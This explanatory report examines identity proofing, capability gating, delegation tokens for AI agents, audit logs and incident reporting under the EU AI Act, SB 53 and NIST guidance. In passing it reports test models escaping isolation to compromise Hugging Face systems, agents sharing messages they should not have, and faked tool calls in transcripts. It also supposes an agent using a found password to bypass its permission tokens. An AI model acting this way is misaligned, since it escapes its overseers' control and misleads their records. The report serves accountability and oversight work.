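# Identity verification, tiered access, tamper-evident logs and incident reporting as duties for operators of high-risk AI systems

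## What are the four duties, and whom would they bind?

An operator of an AI system is anyone with legal duties for it, mainly the organisation that develops it and the organisation that uses it. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed four duties for operators of high-risk systems, roughly those whose failure or misuse could do grave harm: to know who is using the system, to release dangerous capabilities only to suitable users, to keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed, and to report and investigate what goes wrong. The European Union and some American states have enacted parts of these duties. Other parts are only proposals or voluntary practices at some companies.

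Identity verification has two steps that people often confuse. Identity proofing checks that a person or firm is who they claim to be, for instance against a passport or company register. Authentication checks at each later login that the user is the one who passed the proofing. Tiered access, or capability gating, gives users different capabilities depending on how dangerous each capability is and which checks the user has passed. An audit log is a record of events that a system makes automatically while it runs. It is tamper-evident if others can detect a later change or deletion. This is weaker than tamper-proof, because the change may still succeed. Incident reporting means telling an authority about a failure that caused harm or, in some schemes, could have caused it. It usually comes with a post-incident review, which investigates what happened, why, and what must change.

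One reason to make these practices duties is that companies do not reliably follow existing good practice. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a consensus document that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced in Singapore, concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Their companion report covers AI agents, which use tools to take a series of actions with little human direction between steps. Its ten principles include traceable identity, auditability and least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. These three principles closely resemble the first three duties. The consensus document is a research agenda, though, so it supports the aims of the duties more than it supports any particular legal rule.

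### How the duties depend on one another

Suppose a hospital discovers that somebody used an AI model to break into its network. The company behind the model may hold a log of every prompt and action from the account used. If the account was opened with a throwaway email address, the log will record in detail what was done, but not who did it. Checking a passport at sign-up won't identify the person either, unless the company also links the verified identity to the account and the account to each action, a step known as identity binding.

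Software teams already face a version of this problem. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out that a codebase's usual history shows what changed, but not which model and tools an AI agent used to make the change, or whether any person was accountable for it. They propose a signed record that must name an accountable owner. Both work for JFrog, a software company with a commercial interest in the solution, and they describe a design without reporting its use in practice, so the paper is better evidence that the problem exists than that the signed record would solve it.

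Tiered access requires both identity verification and logs. A company must be able to identify its users to treat vetted and unvetted ones differently, and to keep banned users from returning under other names. To check a promise that only vetted firms get a capability, regulators and the company's own managers need a record of who got it and what they did with it.

Incident reports probably depend most on the log. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, models that should have stayed cut off from the internet reached it and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review that found about 1,200 agents exchanging messages they should not have shared. It is hard to see how anyone could have established this without records of what the agents did. The reviewers also found tool-call spoofing, in effect faked use of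 outside programs, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so even a full transcript can mislead. The company that holds the records of an incident also tends to have the most to lose from a frank account, so outsiders have good reason to want logs that show any later editing.

The four duties only partly depend on one another. A log without names can still show that a system keeps making the same mistake, and a company can report a malfunction without knowing who was using the system. How much each duty needs the others depends on the kind of danger, which the term "high-risk" leaves unclear because people use it to mean two different things.

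### Two meanings of "high-risk"

A system is high-risk by use when the danger comes from the task it performs. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, mostly classifies systems this way. *Article 6* sets out two ways a system can count as high-risk. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, where EU product law already requires a third party to assess the product; medical devices are a typical case. The second covers the uses listed in *Annex III*, which include biometrics, border control, exam marking, recruitment and ambulance dispatch.

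Annex III lists AI systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons. This entry covers a bank's scoring of a family that wants a mortgage, but not its scoring of companies or its fraud detection. Even a simple model can be high-risk, because a wrong or biased score can deprive someone of a home. Article 6 allows a provider to conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But that exception never covers a system that profiles people, which in EU law means processing personal data automatically to evaluate such things as a person's economic situation. Credit scoring is close to a textbook case of profiling, so the bank can't rely on the exception.

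A system is high-risk by capability when what the model can do is dangerous, whatever task it is used for. For example, a security firm may want a model that can find flaws in software so that its clients can fix them before criminals exploit them. This purpose is good and does not appear in Annex III, but the same ability would be just as useful to an attacker. The ability has also grown abruptly. Bengio and colleagues report that new models have raised the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1000%.

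The EU AI Act has a separate category close to this one, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It poses systemic risk under the Act if it has "high-impact capabilities", which *Article 3* defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate models by decision. These criteria measure general capability rather than skill at finding software flaws, so a smaller model trained specially for that work could stay well under the threshold.

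California's *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is closer to the plain meaning of a dangerous capability. It applies to developers of the most advanced models. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, it concentrates on four abilities: helping to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; conducting a cyberattack; acting in ways that would be crimes if a human did the same; and evading the control of the developer or user. It also addresses much greater harms than a refused mortgage. Developers must manage the risk that a model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than US$1 billion in damage or loss.

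One system can be high-risk in both senses. A bank could, for example, build its loan scoring on a frontier model that is also good at breaking into computers. The distinction still matters because it changes whose conduct needs monitoring. At the bank, the applicants are at risk and the users are the bank's own staff, so logs and incident reports matter most, and it is worth recording which loan officer accepted or overrode the score. With the flaw-finding model, the customers could cause the harm, so identity checks and tiered access come first.

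### Providers, deployers and other operators

The EU AI Act uses "operator" for six kinds of party: providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The family that applies for the mortgage therefore has no duties as an operator. Neither does a hobbyist who tries out a flaw-finding model at home, although an identity check would cover that kind of user.

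If the bank buys its scoring system from a software company, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank builds the system for its own use, it is both. The security firm is normally a deployer, and the AI company whose model it uses is the provider.

The provider and the deployer have different duties because they control different things. Only the provider can design logging into the system and have it assessed before sale. The EU AI Act's *Obligations of providers and deployers* therefore makes the provider responsible for the conformity assessment (the demonstration that a system meets the Act's requirements), registration and corrective action. The deployer sees what happens in daily use. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition, requires it to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how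 it runs. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A "serious incident" covers deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The last is the most likely for the bank, for example if its scores turn out to discriminate by ethnic origin.

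The provider and the deployer must each keep the automatic logs that they control. If the scoring system runs on the bank's own servers, the bank will usually control the logs. If the bank sends applications to the software company over the internet, the software company may hold much of the record. Banks avoid some duplication because they keep these logs with the documents that financial law already requires, and because complying with the financial rules on internal governance counts as complying with the monitoring duty.

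A deployer can also become a provider. Under *Article 25*, in the European Commission's updated text, this happens if the bank puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or turns a general-purpose system into a loan scorer. The bank then takes on all the provider's obligations, and the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system. The original provider must still supply technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. It seems a maker of general-purpose systems could therefore add one sentence to its terms and leave the bank with a provider's duties and much less help in meeting them. Article 25 separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier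 of the model inside it to agree in writing on information and technical access, which may reduce this problem. It is not obvious from the text how the two rules fit together.

AI agents complicate this division of labour further. Bengio and colleagues write that responsibility for managing agents' risks is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and conclude that no single actor can ensure that agents are reliable and secure.

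### Where the duties stand in law

Most of the EU's duties for systems that are high-risk by use do not apply yet. They were due to apply to the uses in Annex III on 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products under EU safety law, the new date is 2 August 2028, a delay of twelve months according to the law firm Cooley. According to the regulation's preamble, technical standards, guidance and the national authorities were late, and keeping the old date risked a large and unjustified rise in costs. The main regime no longer covers machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements, including logging and incident reporting, to the separate machinery law by 2 August 2028.

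The postponement is longer than the dates suggest, because the Act exempts systems already on the market. If the bank's scoring system goes into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers a system's type and model rather than each copy, so the software company may keep selling the unchanged scorer to other banks in 2028 and later with no new obligations. This gives vendors some reason to release products before the deadline and then avoid significant design changes. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

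The EU's rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, as planned. Cooley notes that the enforcement powers of the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI, also stayed on schedule for 2 August 2026. In December 2026, then, the part of the Act that bears on the security firm's model is in operation, but the part written for the bank's loan scoring is not. The AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities keep the lead for financial institutions.

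The United States has no comparable federal statute, so the relevant laws are state laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law requires developers of advanced models to publish governance frameworks and transparency reports, sets up a mechanism for reporting critical safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers. California's Attorney General enforces it through civil penalties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). New York and Illinois also have frontier-model statutes.

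Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 imposes all four duties. The EU's high-risk rules cover logging and incident reporting, but *Article 12*, which requires the logs, does not require them to be tamper-evident. It requires logs to identify people only for remote biometric identification, where they must record who verified the results. SB 53 covers incident reporting for frontier models. Neither law imposes a general duty to verify users' identities or to withhold dangerous capabilities from users who have not passed a check. A provider may well do both to manage the risks it is responsible for, but for now it largely decides whether the security firm gets the flaw-finding model, and after what checks.

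## How can the people and firms using an AI system be identified?

When an analyst at the security firm applies for the flaw-finding model, the provider needs identity proofing, authentication and identity binding all to work, because a weakness in one can undo the others. For example, a careful passport check achieves little if somebody can buy the analyst's password.

### Proofing a person

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard for identity proofing that federal agencies must follow and companies may. The standard, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), divides the process into three steps. Resolution collects enough information to single out one person. Validation checks that the documents are genuine and their details accurate, for instance against the issuer's records. Verification checks that the applicant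 is the document's rightful owner, often by comparing a live selfie with the photo on the document. A thief using a stolen passport should pass validation but fail verification, because the thief's face doesn't match the photo.

The guidelines grade identity evidence by how hard it is to get and to fake. A bank or mobile phone account can count as "fair" evidence if the issuer checked the customer's identity. "Strong" evidence carries a portrait or other biometric and comes from an issuer under regular public oversight. "Superior" evidence also carries data with the issuer's digital signature, as the chip in a modern passport does. Three identity assurance levels (IALs) build on these grades.

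| Level | What it requires | What it aims to limit |
|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One document of any grade, remotely or in person | Mass automated sign-ups, invented identities, use of leaked personal details |
| IAL2 | One superior document, two strong ones, or one strong and one fair, remotely or in person | Also basic forgeries, stolen documents and simple forms of deception |
| IAL3 | The same documents as IAL2, a session with a trained agent at a controlled site, and a stored biometric sample | Also advanced forgery, theft and deception, and users who later deny having enrolled |

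OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), verification gave access to advanced models, and one person's ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. The current rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* appear stricter, because one person can verify only one account or organisation. Applicants photograph an original, unexpired government ID and take a selfie if asked.

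Anthropic followed with identity checks in April 2026, at first for a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes much the same procedure: a physical photo ID and, in some cases, a live selfie. An outside firm, Persona, runs the check and holds the images. Users may be asked for ID when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks, so many will never be asked.

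Neither company's help page mentions a NIST level. A photographed ID, even a passport, seems to count as one piece of strong evidence, because the signed data on a passport's chip can't be verified from a photograph. That is enough evidence for IAL1 but not for IAL2, unless the company also consults a second source. No check that people complete at home can meet IAL3. Both companies also refuse mobile driver's licences, which NIST accepts as evidence. This makes sense for a process built on photographs, since a picture of a phone screen is easy to fake, but it excludes a type of document whose signature a computer could check.

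### Proofing a firm

NIST's levels apply only to natural persons, so they don't cover the security firm itself. OpenAI asks a business for its legal name, address and activities. If it sees a need, it also asks for a registration or tax number and proof that the applicant may act for the firm. It may compare these details with official registers. Anthropic asks for the legal name, address and registration number, and the representative's own ID. Checks like these can show that a company exists and that a real person represents it, but they provide much less evidence of what the company does or who controls it.

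### Authentication at each login

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) also set three authentication assurance levels (AALs). At AAL1, a password is enough. AAL2 requires two different factors, such as a password and a code from the user's phone, so a stolen password alone doesn't open the account. A fake login page can still trick a user into entering both, and the attacker can pass them on to the real site within seconds. Services at AAL2 must therefore offer a phishing-resistant login method, although ordinary users don't have to use it.

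With a passkey, the user's device holds a secret cryptographic key and proves to the website that it has the key without sending it. The proof works only for the genuine site, so a fake page captures nothing that an attacker could reuse. Many passkeys sync between a person's devices, which is convenient, but someone who breaks into the syncing account may obtain them. AAL3 rules out synced passkeys because it requires a key that cannot leave its hardware. It also requires a second factor and a new login at least every 12 hours.

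OpenAI has tightened the login requirements for its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, now called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced that from 1 June individual members using the most capable cyber models would have to replace passwords with passkeys or security keys. Software passkeys were then acceptable. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* later reported a stricter rule from 1 September 2026, under which members without a passkey on a physical device revert to ordinary access. Yubico (2026), which makes such devices and sells a bundle of them to OpenAI's users, announced on that date that the rule had taken effect, but OpenAI's help page gives existing individual members until 1 October. The device must prove its model when the user registers it, and a passkey on a phone or in a password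 manager does not count.

The rule may still fall short of AAL3. Members need two sign-in methods, but only one has to be a hardware key. If the other is a synced passkey and the account accepts either, an attacker can target the passkey instead. OpenAI has, however, disabled account recovery through email and text messages, a common way for attackers to get in. A member who uses a recovery key must wait 48 hours, and one who loses every key may lose the account permanently. Organisations have the easier option of attesting that their own company login resists phishing, but OpenAI then seems to rely largely on their word.

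### Binding the account to each request

Many people use a model through another company's product. The provider's customer is that company, and there may be thousands of end users the provider doesn't know. OpenAI recommends that such companies attach a "safety identifier" to every request. This is a stable code for each end user, which the company can make by hashing an email address or internal user number. Hashing turns it into a fixed string that doesn't directly reveal the original. OpenAI can then block one abusive user without blocking the company's other users.

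OpenAI does not require these identifiers. It also can't link one to a name without help from the company that created it, and if that company collected only an email address, OpenAI can trace the user no further than that address. A blocked user could register again with a new address, and OpenAI leaves it to the company to prevent this. Companies do benefit from sending identifiers. According to the documentation of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers, all of a customer's users share a single identity with the provider if no identifiers are sent, so one person's violation can get the whole account blocked.

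OpenAI also requires firms in its cyber programme to accept a contract. *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, the Albanian edition of its application form, limits access to an approved organisation, approved software keys and specific user IDs. The firm is responsible for everything anyone does with these credentials. It may not share them with outsiders or resell the capabilities without written consent, and it must report any suspected misuse immediately. This gives the firm a strong reason to know which of its analysts is logged in, even if OpenAI never learns the analyst's name.

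### Know-your-customer rules for computing power

A person who downloads a model and runs it on rented chips needs no account with the model's developer, so the checks above don't apply. That person is still a customer of the company that rents out the chips, and the US government has tried to make such companies identify their customers. Executive Order 13984, of January 2021, required the Department of Commerce to propose identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), the department took a first step in September 2021, but no rule followed. A second order, 14110, added concerns about AI in October 2023.

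The Department of Commerce (2024) published its proposal on 29 January 2024, borrowing the idea of a "Customer Identification Program" from banking law. The law firm Blank Rome describes three main parts. Cloud companies and their foreign resellers would verify their foreign customers' identities. They would also report any who trained large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The department could also restrict or prohibit access for particular foreigners or for people in particular countries.

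The case for placing a duty on companies that rent out specialised chips is that training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips, and relatively few companies can rent out that many. These companies deal with the customer before the dangerous model exists, and they can cut off service, whereas a government can't easily recall chips that have already left the country. Large training runs also stand out from ordinary use, so a rule could in principle focus on them and leave most customers alone. The 2024 proposal was broader, with identity checks for foreign customers in general.

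The duty has gaps, though. It would not cover a laboratory that owns its chips or rents them from a foreign company outside American jurisdiction. An American front company could also rent chips on a foreign laboratory's behalf. And running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so reports of large training runs would not reveal someone using an existing model to attack a hospital.

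No final rule seems to have followed. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a March 2025 copy of the AGORA database of AI policy, lists it as proposed but not enacted. A White House notice of March 2026 continues the national emergency on which Order 13984 depends, but records that a new order revoked Order 14110 in January 2025. The department could therefore probably still revive the identity checks, but the order that called for the reports on AI training is no longer in force.

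Export law fills only part of the gap. In May 2025 the department's export-control bureau announced that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide controls on advanced chips and models. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that no American export control would then restrict cloud computing as such. According to the risk-data firm Kharon, the bureau warned that cloud companies may still need a licence to serve Chinese-headquartered AI developers if the companies know of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Because this duty depends on what a company knows, it gives the company less reason to question its customers than a rule requiring it to do so.

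### How checks fail, and what can be done

**Stolen and forged documents.** NIST's guidelines allow automated scanners to accept up to 10% of forged documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones. Face comparison may wrongly match at most one impostor in 10,000 and fail to recognise at most one genuine user in 100. Masks, printed photographs and similar tricks must succeed less than 7% of the time. These are the limits for a compliant service, not measurements of a real one. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives an error rate on its verification page, so outsiders can't tell from those pages how well the checks work.

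The ceiling for forged documents is quite lenient. If a scanner accepts 10% of forgeries and an attacker submits ten different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is about 65%, assuming each attempt is independent. Limiting attempts helps, but it also hurts honest people whose photographs came out blurred. Comparing the details with the issuer's records is probably a better defence against invented identities, but it can't detect a forgery that copies a real person's details. The face comparison has to catch those.

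Face comparison is also vulnerable, because an attacker can feed an AI-generated video straight into the software in place of camera footage. Temoshok and colleagues require services to look for virtual cameras and signs of manipulation, but they concede that every kind of remote proofing is vulnerable in some way and that the known defences will not stop every attack. An in-person check at IAL3 is the natural answer, but it would be expensive and slow for millions of users, though perhaps reasonable for the few who want the most dangerous capabilities.

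**Shared and resold accounts.** Better authentication does little to stop users who want to share their accounts. NIST says its authentication levels protect against credential theft but not willing disclosure, which "very few technical controls" can detect. A hardware key makes resale harder because, unlike a password, it can't be copied for many buyers. However, its owner can still log in and run other people's requests.

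The one-account-per-person rule gives people a reason not to sell their accounts, since they may be unable to verify another. Providers can also look for accounts that suddenly change country or send far more requests than one analyst could plausibly write. These signs are weak evidence on their own, because an analyst who travels and uses a script to send requests would produce both. A ban on resale in the contract gives the provider grounds to act once it has better evidence, but it won't deter someone who opened the account in order to sell it.

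A front company can pass every check described so far with genuine papers, because it is on the company register and its director has a real passport. To detect one, an operator can ask who ultimately owns and controls the firm, as banks do with many corporate customers, and look for evidence of real work, such as clients who will confirm that they hired it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists ownership among the information a business should have ready, although OpenAI mentions "compliance or risk screening", which may cover it.

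Under OpenAI's cyber terms, a false application is a serious breach of contract, and the customer must pay OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if anyone uses the credentials in violation of the terms. These penalties are a real threat to a security firm with assets and a reputation, but a shell company that its owners plan to abandon has little to lose. It is therefore more important for the provider to keep monitoring shell companies after admitting them.

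Some legitimate researchers have an expired passport, a recently changed name or no government ID. For these cases, NIST provides for trusted referees, who are trained to weigh other evidence and make risk-based decisions. Applicants may also bring someone to vouch for them, for example if they are homeless. Services must design these routes to provide comparable overall assurance, since fraudsters would otherwise pick the easiest one.

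AI providers are less flexible. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification result or explain it. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on the company's community forum, a user complained of being refused after passing Persona's check, and support replied that the programme allowed neither retries nor appeals. OpenAI now allows another attempt in some cases. Anthropic allows several attempts and then offers a form for asking its staff to look at the problem. A fault in OpenAI's verification process suggests why people need a way to challenge a refusal. The company admitted that the fault had led it to remove some members' access, and it told them to reapply without guaranteeing that they would get it back.

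### Why screening needs human review

Identity proofing establishes who a user is, but the provider must still guess whether that user means harm. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious, and an automated check that flags 95% of the malicious accounts and 1% of the rest. These figures are invented, and real checks may well do worse. The check would flag 95 malicious accounts and 9,999 innocent ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would be malicious.

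The check is still useful because it narrows the search from a million accounts to about ten thousand. But if the provider banned everyone it flagged, it would ban about 105 innocent users for every attacker. To get as many true alarms as false ones, it would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%. In its guidelines, NIST applies the same reasoning to searches that compare a new applicant's face with everyone already enrolled. A compliant system is allowed a false match in up to one search in 1,000, or up to 1,000 in a million sign-ups, so NIST forbids a service to refuse anyone because of a match until a person has reviewed it.

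Human review is slow and error-prone. At 15 minutes per account, the 10,094 flags would take one person about 2,500 hours, well over a year's work. Even good reviewers, who correctly identify 90% of the attackers and clear 98% of the innocent users, would block about 86 attackers and 200 innocent users. Providers therefore have a strong reason to start with reversible measures and to offer an appeal to someone who can see the evidence.

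OpenAI's practice only partly fits this. It may first delay responses to a user it suspects while it runs further checks, which makes an innocent person wait a few moments. It blocks an individual safety identifier only when it is highly confident of a violation, but it cannot currently unblock one, so an identifier blocked by mistake stays blocked.

Providers can also raise the share of alarms that are correct by screening fewer people. Suppose that only 10,000 of the million users apply for the flaw-finding model, including all 100 attackers, because they need it. The same check would flag 95 attackers and 99 innocent applicants, so nearly half of the alarms would be correct, and a reviewer could review them all in about 50 hours.

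## How can an AI agent's actions be traced to a responsible person?

Suppose Dana Ruiz, an analyst at the security firm, logs in at 09:00, tells an AI agent to test a hospital's web servers and goes into a meeting. The agent starts a second agent to help, and both agents log in to the scanning software with Ruiz's saved password. At 09:42 the hospital's patient portal crashes. The scanner's log shows only Ruiz's account, so it can't show whether she or an agent caused the crash.

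According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent security, it has quickly become common for people to let agents use their logins. Developers also give agents API keys, which work like passwords for software. Anyone who obtains a key can use it, so the key doesn't prove who is using it, and keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs.

Giving each agent its own login helps trace its actions, but not always to a person. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that existing access software checks each request against a single identity, typically the most recent caller. If Ruiz instructs one agent, which instructs another, which calls the scanner, the scanner's record names the last agent and omits Ruiz. The scanner also can't check whether Ruiz was allowed to test that server. This can lead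 to the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few permissions gets a program with many permissions to misuse them.

### Identifiers, delegation and revocation

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, which for a chatbot is roughly one chat session. Model and account names are too coarse, because one user may run many sessions, and two sessions with the same model can behave very differently if an attacker has hijacked one of them. The ID can include or link to facts such as who runs the system and what incidents it has been involved in. When an agent starts other agents, their IDs can point back to it. An investigator who catches one agent in an influence campaign could then find the agent that launched it and the others.

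An ID is of little use if anyone can copy it. Chan and colleagues consider attackers who alter an ID in transit, forge an ID in somebody else's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against tampering in transit. A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, exposes forgeries. Stopping the misuse of genuine IDs is harder because it requires a verifiable link between the ID and what the agent sends.

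An ID shows which agent acted, but not who authorised it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adds that link with three tokens, which are small pieces of signed data that software presents along with a request. An ID token describes the user, as in many ordinary logins. An agent-ID token describes the agent and can list its limitations. The user signs the third and new part, a delegation token. It contains hashes of the other two, which would no longer match if someone swapped in a different user or agent. It also sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether the user has withdrawn it.

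Users would probably prefer to write these permissions in plain English. South and colleagues suggest that a language model could translate this into exact rules for the user to review. They don't trust plain English as the only control, because a phrase like "sensitive data" has no fixed meaning and an attacker may get the model to interpret it too broadly. They prefer to restrict access to resources, such as servers or folders, because ordinary software can enforce these limits even if the agent has been manipulated. But the user still has to notice mistakes in the translated rules, which gets harder as the rules get longer.

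Permissions should shrink or stay the same each time one agent hands over to another. In Tallam's design, an agent's authority is the intersection of all unexpired permissions along the chain. If P₀ is what Ruiz may do, P₁ is what she allows her first agent and P₂ is what that agent allows the second, the second agent's authority is P₀ ∩ P₁ ∩ P₂. If a hijacked first agent tries to pass on access to a server that Ruiz never gave it, the second agent gets no access because the server is not in P₁.

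Revocation cancels a permission before it expires. If Ruiz withdraws her delegation, every later permission in the chain should fail, but the scanner has to check for the withdrawal. It could check with the firm's login service before each action, which is slow and fails when the service is down. It could instead download a list of cancelled tokens at intervals. With a new list every 15 minutes and an agent that makes ten calls a second, up to 9,000 calls could get through after Ruiz withdraws her delegation. Short expiry times limit the damage without a list, but an agent that works for hours then needs frequent renewals, which add little human control if they are automatic.

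### One delegation from start to finish

Suppose the firm builds such a system and Ruiz starts the job again. The hospital has agreed to tests of servers A and B. Ruiz delegates to a coordinating agent, C-41, which starts a testing agent, T-07. The example combines the tokens of South and colleagues with a signed hand-over between agents. No finished standard prescribes exactly this set of records.

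| Record | Signer | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | The firm's login service | Dana Ruiz logged in at 09:00 with a hardware key |
| Agent-ID token | The firm's login service | C-41 is an agent that the firm runs on the flaw-finding model |
| Delegation token | Ruiz, through her device | C-41 may scan servers A and B for Ruiz until 12:00 and may delegate part of this; hashes of both tokens above |
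| Second agent-ID token | The firm's login service | T-07 is an agent that C-41 started at 09:20 |
| Hand-over token | C-41 | T-07 may scan server B for Ruiz until 10:00 and may not delegate further; hashes of the delegation token and T-07's ID token |
| Tool call | T-07 | Scan server B at 09:42, with the chain above attached |

Before it runs the scan, the scanner checks every signature and expiry time, confirms that T-07 received no more permissions than C-41 held, and checks that no token has been cancelled. It also checks that T-07 holds the secret key that matches its token, so someone who copies only the token can't use it. It then checks that Ruiz is assigned to this client.

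If the portal on server B crashes at 09:42, an investigator can start from the scanner's record and work back through T-07 and C-41 to Ruiz. The records would show that she authorised a scan of that server and that it took place within the permitted time, but not why T-07 chose settings that crashed the server's portal. T-07 may have made a mistake, or it may have read a web page containing hidden instructions (an attack called prompt injection). To find out, the investigator would also need the agents' transcripts. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions asked for records that separate human intent from agent execution. The tokens do this only partly, because they record what Ruiz permitted, which may be broader than what she wanted.

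If server C crashes instead, the chain can help narrow down the cause. No valid token covers server C, so either the scanner failed to enforce the limits or somebody reached the server by another route. For example, an agent might have found Ruiz's password in a file. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, warns that delegation records can't settle such a case, because they show that a permission was valid but not that the agent acted through it. The firm therefore has to keep Ruiz's passwords and open sessions out of the agents' reach, or the agents could bypass the tokens.

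Some actions are serious enough to need a person's approval at the moment they happen. Reece proposes tying each approval to one exact action, allowing it to be used only once, and preventing agents along the chain from dropping the requirement. But if an agent runs with Ruiz's own credentials, no record can prove that she rather than the agent gave the approval. People who get frequent requests also learn to click "allow" without reading them. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals send login prompts until the victim accepts one.

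### How far the standards have come

Chan and colleagues want outsiders to know which system they are dealing with, and would attach the user's identity only where the stakes are high. South and colleagues want every delegation to be traceable to a person, and they reuse two existing login standards, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth already lets a calendar app read a user's flight bookings without getting the user's airline password, and OpenID Connect adds information about who the user is. An AI provider could issue the tokens for its own agents, so many users might notice little change. This could reduce privacy, because a company that handles all these logins could track a person's agents from service to service.

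Tobin South also led a broader whitepaper from the OpenID Foundation (2025), the body behind OpenID Connect. It describes what companies can do with today's standards and sets out problems for later work, such as agents that act for several users. If Ruiz and a colleague share an agent, giving it both people's permissions lets each use the other's, while giving it only the permissions they have in common may prevent useful work. The foundation's community group on the subject does not write standards, according to Biometric Update's *OpenID forms group to address silos between id and identity communities*.

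NIST is working on practical guidance through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outlined a possible project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Much of the paper consists of questions, such as whether an agent's identity should last for one task or longer, and how to tie its actions to a human's authorisation. The project would cover agents inside companies and initially exclude those from untrusted sources. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a 10 November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which still describes the project's demonstration as planned.

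Much of the technology a single company needs already exists. Besides OAuth and OpenID Connect, it includes SPIFFE, an established framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta, proposes applying such standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has adopted the draft for further work, but this does not make it an approved standard.

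No standard defines a portable record of who delegated what to whom, according to the IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), one of several dozen competing drafts. An existing OAuth extension for exchanging tokens can record that one party acts for another, but Reece points out that it doesn't let an outsider verify that permissions narrowed at every step, or that the person at the start remained the same throughout. Zhu, Krishnan and Parecki's *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (2026) proposes a field that would carry the whole chain of delegation inside the token. A later version, Liu's *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026), expires on 8 December 2026 unless renewed, because IETF drafts last six months at most.

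There is little evidence from working systems. Tallam built the core of the proposed design and found that permissions narrowed correctly in every trial. Each decision took a few millionths of a second, so speed seems unlikely to be the obstacle, but the tests did not include a full system with live agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented deployments reliably let people trace an agent's actions to a person, keep those actions within what that person delegated, and contest them afterwards.

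### Agents that carry no identifier

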